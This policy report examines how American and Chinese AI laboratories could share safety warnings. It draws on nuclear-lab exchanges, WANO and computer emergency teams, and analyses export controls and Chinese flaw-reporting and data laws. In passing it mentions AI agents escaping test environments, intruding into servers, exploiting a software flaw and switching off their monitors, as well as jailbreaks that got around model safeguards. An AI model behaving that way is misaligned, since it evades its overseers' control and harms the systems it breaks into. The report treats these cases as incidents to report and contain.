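|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China laboratories, from 1994 | Three American weapons laboratories, China's weapons institute and a civilian one | Ways to guard and keep count of nuclear material | A joint demonstration in 1998 | China broke off contact after the Cox Report |
| US–Russia laboratories, from 1992 | The same American laboratories and their Russian counterparts | Basic science and security methods, with American money | Better protection for Russian nuclear material | Russia stopped most of the security work in 2014 |
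| Locks for nuclear weapons | The United States with the Soviet Union and China | The general idea with Moscow, no help for Beijing | Moscow learned of the idea | Washington refused China's request |
| WANO, from 1989 | Companies and agencies that run nuclear power plants | Event reports and visits to each other's plants | Reviews of every plant in the world | It continues |

### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

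The contacts owed a lot to a friendship between two physicists. Ray Nix of Los Alamos and Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai had worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. Yang visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978, and over the next 16 years he introduced the laboratory's leaders to the designers of China's nuclear weapons. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Yang also got Americans into China's nuclear test site. Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped to start the programme he describes.

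In 1994 Yang advised Hecker to visit China's weapons institute, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, as a scientist rather than as an official, who would have to go through the military authorities in Beijing. Yang warned that there should be "no mixing". The institute's director could approve visits and joint work with foreign scientists himself, and needed permission from above only when foreign officials were involved. A Chinese nuclear weapons institute was therefore probably freer to deal with Americans in 1994 than a Chinese AI company is today.

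Hecker and four colleagues went that October and found their hosts candid and curious. China tested a nuclear device that same week without the visitors knowing. Good relations between scientists gave the Americans an unusual view of the institute but left them far from knowing everything it was doing.

The State Department authorised a formal programme in July 1994, which *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes. Officials did not take part in the exchanges, but a group from six American agencies oversaw them and limited them to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Each side contributed equipment and staff, and no American money went to China. Hecker had wanted to begin with basic science, and complains that the laboratories lost the close ties they had built because of the oversight. He may be right, but Washington probably would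 not have approved a freer programme when most officials were worried about Chinese spying.

The main project was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of how to guard and account for nuclear material. The Chinese provided a vault-like room, the material and the instruments for measuring it. The Americans provided sensors, a computer that displayed alarms, and accounting software. Engineers had visited each other's laboratories beforehand to agree on the specifications. Chinese officials could see how the parts worked together, and neither side had to explain how it built a weapon. AI laboratories could similarly show each other how they keep an agent inside a test environment, using an open-weight model that both already have.

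Not every harmless-looking project went ahead. In 1996 the Americans proposed comparing seismic recordings from mines in both countries, which would help analysts distinguish mine blasts from nuclear tests. According to Prindle, one Chinese institute declined because the work was outside its remit, and another feared the data could help Americans work out how powerful China's past tests had been. An AI laboratory might likewise refuse to share a test log that looks harmless to outsiders, because it knows better than they do what a rival could infer from it.

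The Americans had more success with a two-day workshop in August 1997 on how scientists help governments control nuclear exports. Eighteen Chinese staff travelled 28 hours to attend. One of the institute's representatives said afterwards that China needed its weapons experts to play a similar role, since they knew which technologies were critical. If it lasted, this result was useful because it gave Chinese experts an argument to use with their own government.

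### How the Cox Report ended the exchange

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China held detailed information about American warheads. In 1998 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox began investigating whether American satellite companies had given missile technology to China, and it later extended the inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. The committee concluded that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American warheads. In March 1999 the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and within two days the government dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

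A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the evidence for the CIA's director, found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, but had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. Even the Cox committee admitted, in a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, that unknowns made it hard to judge how far the losses had sped up China's weapons programme.

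There is much less evidence that secrets leaked through the formal exchange. Di Capua replies in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that elaborate controls governed the contacts from the beginning. His reply appeared in an assessment of the Cox Report by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, who found that some of the report's facts were wrong and several of its conclusions unwarranted. The timing also supports the programme's defence, since the informant came forward in 1995, two years before the joint technical projects began. The informal visits of the 1980s could still have been the source, but nobody has shown that they were.

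The accusation ended the exchange anyway. The Cox committee recommended that inspectors general from five agencies examine the risks of scientific exchanges with China. American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact, and Beijing broke off relations with the laboratories. The Jeremiah panel had pointed out that such contacts could be valuable for safety and for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but this had little effect.

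By 2004 the Chinese weapons institute was willing to resume cooperation. Its superiors asked for a letter from a senior American official saying that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues in Washington to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". According to Hecker, the Chinese insisted on both words because the Cox Report had humiliated them at home. Even friends and relatives seemed to believe that the scientists had stolen their achievements.

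American accusations of distillation could have a similar effect on engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. If they agreed to join a safety channel, they would have reason to ask for public acknowledgement that they had something to contribute. The two governments could also confirm in writing each year that the contact was lawful and useful to both countries. That would be easy while relations were good, and it might save a later official from having to work out how to justify the contact during a scandal.

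Work on nuclear security continued with Chinese civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. They also both paid for a training centre that opened in 2016 and can teach about 2,000 people a year, according to SHINE's *China-US nuclear security center starts operation*. Hecker believes that some of this knowledge reached the weapons institute through its civilian colleagues, but he cannot say how much. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed restarting the laboratory exchange with "less sensitive activities", as Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported, but nobody took up the idea.

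### Why the Russian programme went further

The American laboratories had a much larger programme with Russia. Hecker first visited Russia's weapons-design institutes in 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed. The institutes were desperately short of money, and the American government feared that someone would steal or sell nuclear material. *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a history that Hecker edited, collects the recollections of scientists on both sides.

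The American and Russian scientists began with basic physics and moved on to more sensitive subjects, including the security of nuclear material, as they came to know each other. They also met as equals, since the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054. China had carried out about 45, so it could learn more from an exchange, and the Americans faced a greater risk. Prindle adds that the Russian programme had far more money and was a response to an emergency, while the Chinese one was meant to prepare for later cooperation.

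Russia stopped most of the joint security work on its territory at the end of 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations with Washington. Twenty years of friendships between the two countries' experts did not prevent this, but Russia kept the alarms, fences and training it had already received. Similarly, if a channel between AI laboratories closed after several years of warnings about AI agents, a laboratory that had received them would keep what it had learned, although those lessons would go out of date faster than physical security equipment.

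China and Russia began their own exchange between weapons laboratories in 1992, and it was still running in 2020. Hecker found many references to weapons science in Russian sources, but few to nuclear security, smuggling or terrorism. Exchanges between countries on good terms don't necessarily cover safety, so somebody has to put it on the agenda.

### Would you give your rival a better lock?

A permissive action link is an electronic lock that prevents anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. A country has reason to want its rival to have these locks, because a rogue officer or a thief might otherwise use the rival's weapons against it. In 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt the idea.

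The United States, however, refused to help China with such locks. In the early 1980s, Chinese specialists asked for help from Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos who was visiting their test site. He passed on the request, but Energy Department officials said the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument also looks weak, because the treaty recognises China as a nuclear power, and its ban on helping others build weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear powers from emerging. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China might have got help with locks from Russia. If so, the Americans had lost some influence by refusing, without keeping the technology from China.

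In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether a government shares safety technology with a rival depends on the type of technology as well as on its interest in making the rival safer. A government can share a simple device by describing the general idea and letting the rival's engineers work out the rest. A complex device requires tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and find hard to write down. Engineers need long contact to pass on this knowledge, which increases the risk that they will reveal something about the weapon itself. Governments are therefore more likely to share complex safety technology when scientists on the two sides already have a strong working relationship.

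Ding's theory fits the difference between Russia, where scientists worked together for years, and China, where they had only begun. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that Russia was weak and in crisis in the 1990s, while China was a rising power that Washington suspected of spying. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much the scientists' relationships mattered.

The distinction between simple and complex technology is still useful for AI. Anthropic needed only a short public statement from OpenAI to know to search its own test records. A system for monitoring agents would be much harder to pass on, because it depends on the laboratory's own models, its logs, and staff who have learned which alerts to take seriously. Laboratories that barely know each other should start with knowledge that fits on a page of plain text.

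### The companies that run nuclear power plants

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 convinced nuclear operators that an accident at one plant affected all of them. In May 1989, while the Berlin Wall was still standing, they met in Moscow to sign the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reports that 150 operating organisations from 31 countries took part. They wanted a shared database, faster exchange of information and direct contact between the staff of different plants.

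American nuclear operators founded their own institute after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* reports that the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) later based many of its programmes on it. The Frontier Model Forum could be a similar starting point for AI, but it also has the job of catching Chinese labs that copy its members' products. The American institute had no such role with Soviet operators.

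Members report unusual events at their plants to the association. Its analysts write up some events individually and combine others into broader, confidential reports on a recurring weakness, according to NS Energy. Members also lend experts for peer reviews, in which a visiting team examines how a plant operates. The first took place at Paks in Hungary in 1992. By 2018 each review also produced a confidential numerical safety rating, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). An operator can therefore disclose a weakness to its peers without giving the public or its regulator a score.

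WANO's own figures for 2010 show how much can go wrong in a well-established exchange. It had reviewed every nuclear station in the world at least once, but 21 had gone longer than the six-year target between reviews, some of them 10 to 13 years. About 30 reactors never reported any events. Most worryingly, 62% of the year's most important events were directly related to experience already on file with the industry, which operators had received but not applied well enough.

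After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Laurent Stricker, chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), said that the industry had been overconfident and that its safety work had not covered reactor design, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011). That October, the association's members met in Shenzhen and voted unanimously for reforms, including stronger peer reviews and a plan for responding to accidents. At the same meeting, a Russian succeeded a Chinese executive as president, according to WANO (2015). The association later said that every reactor was now reporting.

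The number of accidents WANO has prevented is difficult to estimate because regulators and operators made many other improvements over the same period. Given the figures from 2010, an AI channel should probably measure what recipients do with notices as well as how many they receive. A laboratory could report after 30 days whether it had searched its logs and changed anything.

Chinese companies have remained in the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) despite political tensions. The association represents operators of more than 460 reactors, and Nuclear Engineering International lists four large Chinese power companies among its members. WANO registered a branch in Shanghai in April 2020, when relations between Washington and Beijing were already poor. Dalton (2020), in *WANO / Safety Organisation Completes Registration Of China Branch Office*, reports that three of the branch's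 deputy directors came from Chinese operators.

### Computer emergency teams

The work of national computer emergency teams is closer to that of an AI laboratory's emergency desk. If computers in China are attacking an American network, the American team can send the computers' addresses to its Chinese counterpart and ask for help stopping the attack. The teams don't first have to establish who is behind it, since a criminal may have taken over the computers without their owners' knowledge. American and Chinese teams both belong to FIRST, a worldwide association of incident responders founded in 1990.

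Political disputes can affect this work too. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export restrictions. Still, exchanging technical facts has been easier than agreeing on conduct, because something like a list of network addresses is easier to check than a promise. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal commercial secrets through hacking to benefit their companies. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

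### What the successful exchanges had in common

Political cover mattered most to the weapons laboratories. Charles Curtis, the senior Energy Department official who championed the Chinese programme, left in 1997, two years before the programme needed defending. Kimmel thinks a clear statement from the two presidents can give officials "top-cover" for practical work on AI. The September 2026 agreement provides some of that cover, but not yet for companies.

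Political cover is easier to get for talks on a narrow subject. Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of talks with China to rate 12 possible topics for an official AI dialogue. They gave only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software, a better than even chance of progress. Six people involved in unofficial AI safety dialogues were more optimistic about almost every topic. Both groups are tiny, but the former officials have seen more of these talks fail. Laboratories could also work directly on the second of the officials' two topics.

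Personal ties got the nuclear exchanges started and sometimes kept them going. After Hecker left Los Alamos for Stanford University, he resumed work with many of the same Chinese experts. They had first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and it took several visits and workshops to change their minds. Persuading them would have been hard through a channel that consisted only of forms. But AI researchers change jobs often, which makes personal ties fragile, so each laboratory should introduce several people to the other side, including some junior ones.

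These exchanges depended less on trust than one might expect. David Edelman told Brookings that its long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University rests on mutual interest, and that the American and Chinese governments do not trust each other on AI. The founders of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) could work together without liking each other's governments, as long as they believed that the next accident would hurt them wherever it happened.

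### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, but private companies develop AI. Edelman points out that no state has a monopoly on AI. A government could tell Los Alamos scientists what they were allowed to discuss and pay for their trip. Staff at OpenAI and Alibaba would have to justify the effort to executives and lawyers, and either company could withdraw if it lost interest. But the companies could set up a duty desk in weeks, without waiting for six agencies to agree.

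A bigger difference from WANO is that AI laboratories are commercial rivals, selling similar products to many of the same customers around the world. A nuclear plant in Guangdong does not take customers from one in Georgia, so its engineers can describe a faulty valve without helping a competitor. But a report that Moonshot AI's Kimi is easy to hijack could help OpenAI win a contract, which gives Moonshot a reason not to share it. Nuclear operators also share a reputation, because an accident at one reactor may turn voters against all of them. AI companies may come to share one if accidents get worse, but for now an accident at one company can still help its rivals.

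AI also changes much faster. The formal Chinese laboratory programme took four years to go from a letter of authorisation to its main demonstration. WANO took three years to carry out its first peer review and nine to publish its first report on recurring weaknesses. At that pace, participants in an AI exchange would be discussing models nobody used any more. The exchange would have to rely on methods that outlast a particular model, such as procedures for cutting off an agent's internet access or reaching the right person at night.

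Safety knowledge and capability overlap more in AI than in nuclear security, and this is the hardest difference to overcome. A visitor can learn little about building a bomb from the alarm on a vault, but a method for making an agent follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful to customers. Containment, logging and emergency procedures are easier to separate from the model itself, which makes them AI laboratories' closest equivalent to the vault in Beijing.

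Hecker believes that Chinese visitors to the American weapons laboratories were less interested in particular secrets than in how the laboratories trained people and organised research. China later rebuilt its own institute along similar lines. Similarly, an AI laboratory could remove every test score and line of code from an exchange and still teach a rival something valuable about running a laboratory.

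## What do export controls and security laws allow the laboratories to exchange?

An American laboratory can give a Chinese one its emergency telephone number without permission, and can usually tell it that an AI agent has entered its servers. American export law becomes restrictive when a message explains an unpublished technical method, or when the recipient, like Zhipu, is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Chinese law is vaguer, and engineers at Chinese laboratories often can't know in advance what officials will treat as a secret. A Chinese laboratory may tell a foreign company about a flaw in that company's own product, but may not tell other foreigners until the flaw is public.

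### What American law counts as technology

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the statutory definition of technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. A telephone number does not meet this definition, and in most cases neither does a warning that an agent has entered a server, with a list of the accounts to disable. Instructions for building a tool that breaks into servers may well meet it.

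Technology that is subject to the regulations but not on their list of controlled items is classified as EAR99. A company can normally send it to China without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted. The list has no entry for AI safety, so a laboratory's lawyer would mainly check whether a message contains something controlled for another reason, such as know-how for hacking or for producing a dangerous virus.

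The regulations do not cover published information, so an American laboratory can send Zhipu OpenAI's public report on the Hugging Face intrusion. It could also publish a short notice about a near miss and telephone Chinese laboratories immediately afterwards. Publishing a notice would not work for an unrepaired software flaw, because attackers would read it too.

Fundamental research is also exempt. The regulations define it as research whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A team studying why agents switch off their monitors could discuss its work with colleagues in Beijing if it intended to publish the results. Promising to keep a near miss secret for 90 days might weaken the team's claim to the exemption. The regulations allow brief reviews before publication to protect patents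 and confidential business information, but do not mention delays for safety.

Exports can also happen inside the United States. The deemed export rule treats giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology or source code as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident of the United States. The rule would apply to a visiting engineer from Alibaba and to a Chinese citizen on OpenAI's emergency desk. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that, according to the Commerce Department, "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily enough to count as an export. A visitor could probably watch a demonstration of a sandbox, but reading its code for an afternoon would be riskier if the code were controlled.

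### The exemption for flaws and attacks

Security researchers have already won an export-control exemption that would cover many safety messages. In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed controls on hacking tools that were broad enough to restrict ordinary defensive work. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), companies including Google and Facebook objected, and governments later renegotiated the language to exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

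The American version of the exemption has two parts. The first concerns the control on know-how for developing "intrusion software", roughly programs that get around a computer's defences. Commerce does not apply this control to information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that this information is then classified as EAR99.

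The second part is a licence exception for a wider range of items, including some software tools. The current text of eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* allows Americans to send these items to private recipients in China for the same two purposes, but not to government recipients. Government recipients include research institutions that a government operates, which might cover the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Law360 (2022) points out that the first part has no such limit. An American laboratory could therefore probably send the Shanghai institution a written description of a flaw, but not a controlled tool for reproducing the attack.

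Both parts depend on who receives the message. In the definitions that HSF Kramer (2021) quotes, the recipient must be "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation". A company with an intruder on its servers clearly qualifies, and so does Alibaba if the flaw is in its own software. It is less clear whether Alibaba would qualify if the warning concerned an unrepaired flaw in Artifactory, the JFrog product that OpenAI's agents exploited. JFrog has to write the fix, but Alibaba would have to protect its own copy in the meantime.

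A method for eliciting a model's hacking skills would not qualify merely because a laboratory uses it in safety tests. The definitions cover people who are repairing a flaw or dealing with an incident, whereas the recipient would be measuring how dangerous the model is.

### Which Chinese laboratories are on the Entity List?

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that had helped host a scientists' dialogue on AI safety in Beijing a year earlier. It does not appear to have removed either. SenseTime and iFlytek, two older AI companies, have been on the list since 2019.

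Reuters (2026) reported in June that a committee of several agencies had approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, but that Commerce had not published the decision. A listing has no legal force until it is published, and Commerce does not appear to have published this one by late November. Moonshot AI and Alibaba do not appear to be on the list either.

Alibaba and Baidu are on a different list. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reports that the Pentagon named both as Chinese military companies in June. That designation mainly affects defence contracts and does not require an American laboratory to get a licence before sending either company a message. A laboratory that sells to the Pentagon might still hesitate to be seen dealing with them.

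Entity List entries are usually very broad. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) describes the additions of 25 November, which require a licence "for all items subject to the EAR", with a presumption of denial. These items include EAR99 technology, so a vulnerability report that an American laboratory could send to Moonshot AI without a licence may need one if it goes to Zhipu.

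As a result, an American laboratory that found a flaw in Zhipu's GLM could publish the details without a licence, but might need one to tell Zhipu privately first, even though publishing is more dangerous. Zhipu could warn OpenAI more easily, because the list restricts what Americans supply, not what they receive. OpenAI could then thank Zhipu and search its own logs.

Lawyers have reason to be careful even where the rules probably allow a message. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) counted seven export enforcement actions in roughly the first half of 2026, six of them arising from the Entity List. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes one case in which the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, after its compliance staff applied the wrong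 legal test. That case concerned chipmaking machinery, which is very different from a safety notice, but a company that expects no revenue from a notice won't want to take even a small risk of such a penalty.

The list's restrictions may also soon cover more companies. A rule that Commerce has suspended would extend them to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets the suspension to end on 10 January 2027. Laboratories should therefore design the core of an emergency message so that they can send it to any recipient, listed or not. Otherwise a channel with DeepSeek could become unusable as soon as Commerce published a decision to list the company.

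### Model weights and the order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department currently has no export control specific to model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created one for the most advanced models in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the control was still in the regulations a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

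Laboratories still can't assume they may send closed weights wherever they like. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, so the Entity List and the rules on forbidden uses would still apply. The regulations exclude published technology, including weights that a developer has made available for anyone to download.

The November rule also restricts the export of advanced chips to data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. American and Chinese laboratories testing a model together in a sealed environment would normally need far fewer.

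The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic is a bigger problem for testing. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its foreign employees in the United States. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a copy of the letter seen by Reuters (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

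Until then, lawyers had good reason to think that a Chinese tester could use an American model over the internet without a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes how Commerce had advised for years that foreigners' use of software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. But the June letter treated access to a model as an export in itself.

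The legal case for that reading looks weak. The Harvard essay points out that a user who sends a prompt never sees the weights or the source code. The rule on deemed exports explicitly leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though people can reverse-engineer it. That exclusion weakens one reply Commerce might make, that a rival can copy a model through distillation. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce does not already have that power. An Anthropic customer has challenged the order in court.

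Commerce could send a similar letter at any time, however. Its export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order had not needed review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026). Such letters are normally private, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that they often come before wider public restrictions. An American laboratory that offered Alibaba a login for safety tests would be relying on old advice that Commerce has recently ignored.

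The order also gives laboratories a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses. It came after another American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and also found in other models, but it lost the use of its best products for over two weeks. Other laboratories may now hesitate to describe a jailbreak to anyone, especially a Chinese competitor.

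The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. If so, a laboratory might need a licence to send a transcript of a model explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, even as evidence of a safety failure. The laboratory could avoid the question by describing the failure and leaving out the answer.

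None of these exemptions covers classified information. The June executive order on AI provides for secret government tests of models' hacking abilities, and the level at which a model counts as dangerous may also be secret, according to Asia Society. A laboratory that learned its result could not share it with a Chinese company, even as a warning.

### Chinese companies have two days to report a flaw

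China's main rules on software flaws took effect on 1 September 2021. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued them jointly. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to MIIT within two days. The rules also forbid anyone who finds a flaw from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the company that provides the product.

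If Alibaba finds a flaw in Anthropic's software, it may tell Anthropic, but it must not tell OpenAI until the flaw is public, even if OpenAI uses the same software. If an American laboratory tells Alibaba about a flaw in Alibaba's own software, MIIT should have the report within two days, so the laboratory should leave out anything it would not want the ministry to read.

In practice the duty to report seems to extend beyond a company's own products. Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4Shell flaw to the software's maintainers, and MIIT learned of it from others about two weeks later. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats. The penalty was mild, but Chinese security teams will have understood that the ministry wants to hear about serious flaws early.

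American officials worry about where these reports go next. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the reports reach an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Spies could use a flaw before the software's maker fixes it. This also matters for the American licence exception for tools, which does not apply if the sender has reason to know that someone will use them to break into systems without permission. A short written description is safer, both legally and practically.

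Since September 2026, the European Union has also required makers of digital products to report flaws within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting them. China's rule is broader because it includes flaws that nobody has yet exploited.

It is unclear whether the 2021 rules cover jailbreaks. They apply to "network products", which include software, but a jailbreak may exploit a weakness in what a model has learned rather than a programming error. Officials may still interpret the term broadly, since China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude. A cautious Chinese laboratory would report a serious jailbreak to the ministry without waiting to find out whether the rules require it.

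### Data, secrets and espionage

A warning can usually leave out personal information, which makes it easier to comply with China's data laws. The Personal Information Protection Law generally requires a company to inform people and get their separate consent before sending their information abroad. Rules from March 2024 waive the heavier procedures, such as a government security assessment, for many small transfers, but the duty to inform people generally remains. These laws would be little obstacle to sharing a list of file fingerprints, but they could make it much harder to share a log of customers' conversations.

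"Important data" also needs a security assessment before it leaves China. The 2024 rules made compliance easier: companies need not treat data as important unless a regulator has notified them or publicly designated it as such. Most accounts of a model's odd behaviour in a test should therefore not need this assessment, though details of an attack on a power company might.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law is more awkward because it forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. American laboratories would want to pass some warnings to their government, and the FBI might become involved if the incident looked like a crime. A Chinese laboratory could reasonably fear that a log it had sent to OpenAI would end up as evidence. The American laboratory could agree to pass on the warning but ask the Chinese laboratory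 before handing over any attached logs, although a court could still order it to hand them over.

China's law on state secrets leaves more to officials' judgement. It covers secrets in science and technology, and since May 2024 it has also required state bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. State-backed laboratories and companies with government contracts have the most reason to worry about this. If a test showed that Kimi could attack a particular kind of industrial controller, Moonshot AI might consider the result useful safety evidence, but an official might consider it a military secret.

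China widened its Counter-Espionage Law in July 2023. Espionage can now include illegally giving foreigners documents or data "related to national security and interests", even if the material is not a state secret. The law does not define the limits of those interests. American law can also be harsh, since deliberate export violations carry up to 20 years in prison, but an American company can read the control list and ask the Commerce Department for an opinion. A Chinese engineer deciding whether to answer a question from OpenAI has much less guidance.

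Laboratories can more easily report an attack to the authorities in their own country, because the rules are clear. Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. A Chinese laboratory that found an American agent on its servers would therefore have to tell regulators quickly, and could reply to the American laboratory at the same time.

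### Antitrust and political scrutiny

Antitrust law should be a minor obstacle. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Warnings about escaped agents serve a similar purpose, so they should raise few concerns if the companies leave out prices, customers and product plans. An agreement to delay releases would be riskier, because it would limit competition directly. The antitrust exemption that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed has become part of the annual defence bill, according to a person cited by Claims Journal, but in September its chances of passing before the end of the year looked slim.

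Politics may deter American companies more than any of these laws. According to Maxwell, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China, are investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. A committee that asked for a company's correspondence with Moonshot AI would probably also receive any safety warnings in it, although neither the inquiry nor the disclosure rule the administration is discussing is aimed at such warnings.

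DeepSeek would attract the most suspicion. A State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations. The accusation is a legal problem as well as a political embarrassment, because American rules require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the sender knows it is for a military intelligence user. One official's accusation may not amount to knowledge, but an American laboratory's lawyers would have to consider it before approving a technical message.

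Chinese researchers also face limits on travel. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. How strictly these limits apply now is unclear. Concordia AI's staff were able to travel to San Francisco in October 2026, but they do not build frontier models. Engineers from the laboratories might find it easier to meet in Singapore, or to exchange encryption keys when Americans visit China.

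### Six messages

The table applies these rules to unpublished messages and shows the likely legal position. Neither government has ruled on any of the examples. The last column concerns Chinese law only.

| Message | American laboratory to Moonshot AI | American laboratory to Zhipu | Chinese laboratory to an American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone number of the emergency desk | Plainly allowed | Plainly allowed | Plainly allowed |
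| Accounts to disable and addresses to block during an intrusion | Plainly allowed | Plainly allowed | Uncertain |
| Account of a near miss, without test scores or methods | Plainly allowed | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Unrepaired flaw in another company's software that both laboratories run | Uncertain | Licence needed | Approval needed |
| Login for testing a closed model that is already on sale | Uncertain | Uncertain | Plainly allowed |
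| Unpublished method for eliciting a model's hacking skills | Licence needed | Licence needed | Uncertain |

"Approval needed" may overstate the Chinese laboratory's freedom to share the software flaw, because the 2021 rules prohibit the message and don't describe a way to get permission. The elicitation method needs an American licence if it would help someone develop working attacks. A method for detecting whether a model is lying would be much less likely to need one, at least for an unlisted recipient.

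### Guidance that would settle the doubtful cases

The Commerce Department could resolve most of the uncertainty about the American rules with a few pages of guidance. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) has published questions and answers on the cybersecurity rules, including one on sharing security-testing tools with private customers in China. A similar document could confirm that a warning about an escaped AI agent counts as incident response, and that a laboratory affected by a flaw counts as responsible for remediation even if another company writes the fix. It should also state whether providing a login for safety testing counts as an export. A laboratory could instead ask Commerce for an advisory opinion, but the opinion would cover only the facts in the laboratory's request.

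Lifting a licence requirement for Zhipu would take a formal authorisation from Commerce, not just questions and answers. Commerce issued such an authorisation after it put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, temporarily allowing Americans to tell the company about security flaws in its products. In August 2020 it replaced this with a narrower, permanent permission for security research needed to keep existing networks reliable. An equivalent for AI could allow American laboratories to send vulnerability reports and incident warnings to laboratories on the list, but not weights, source code or elicitation methods.

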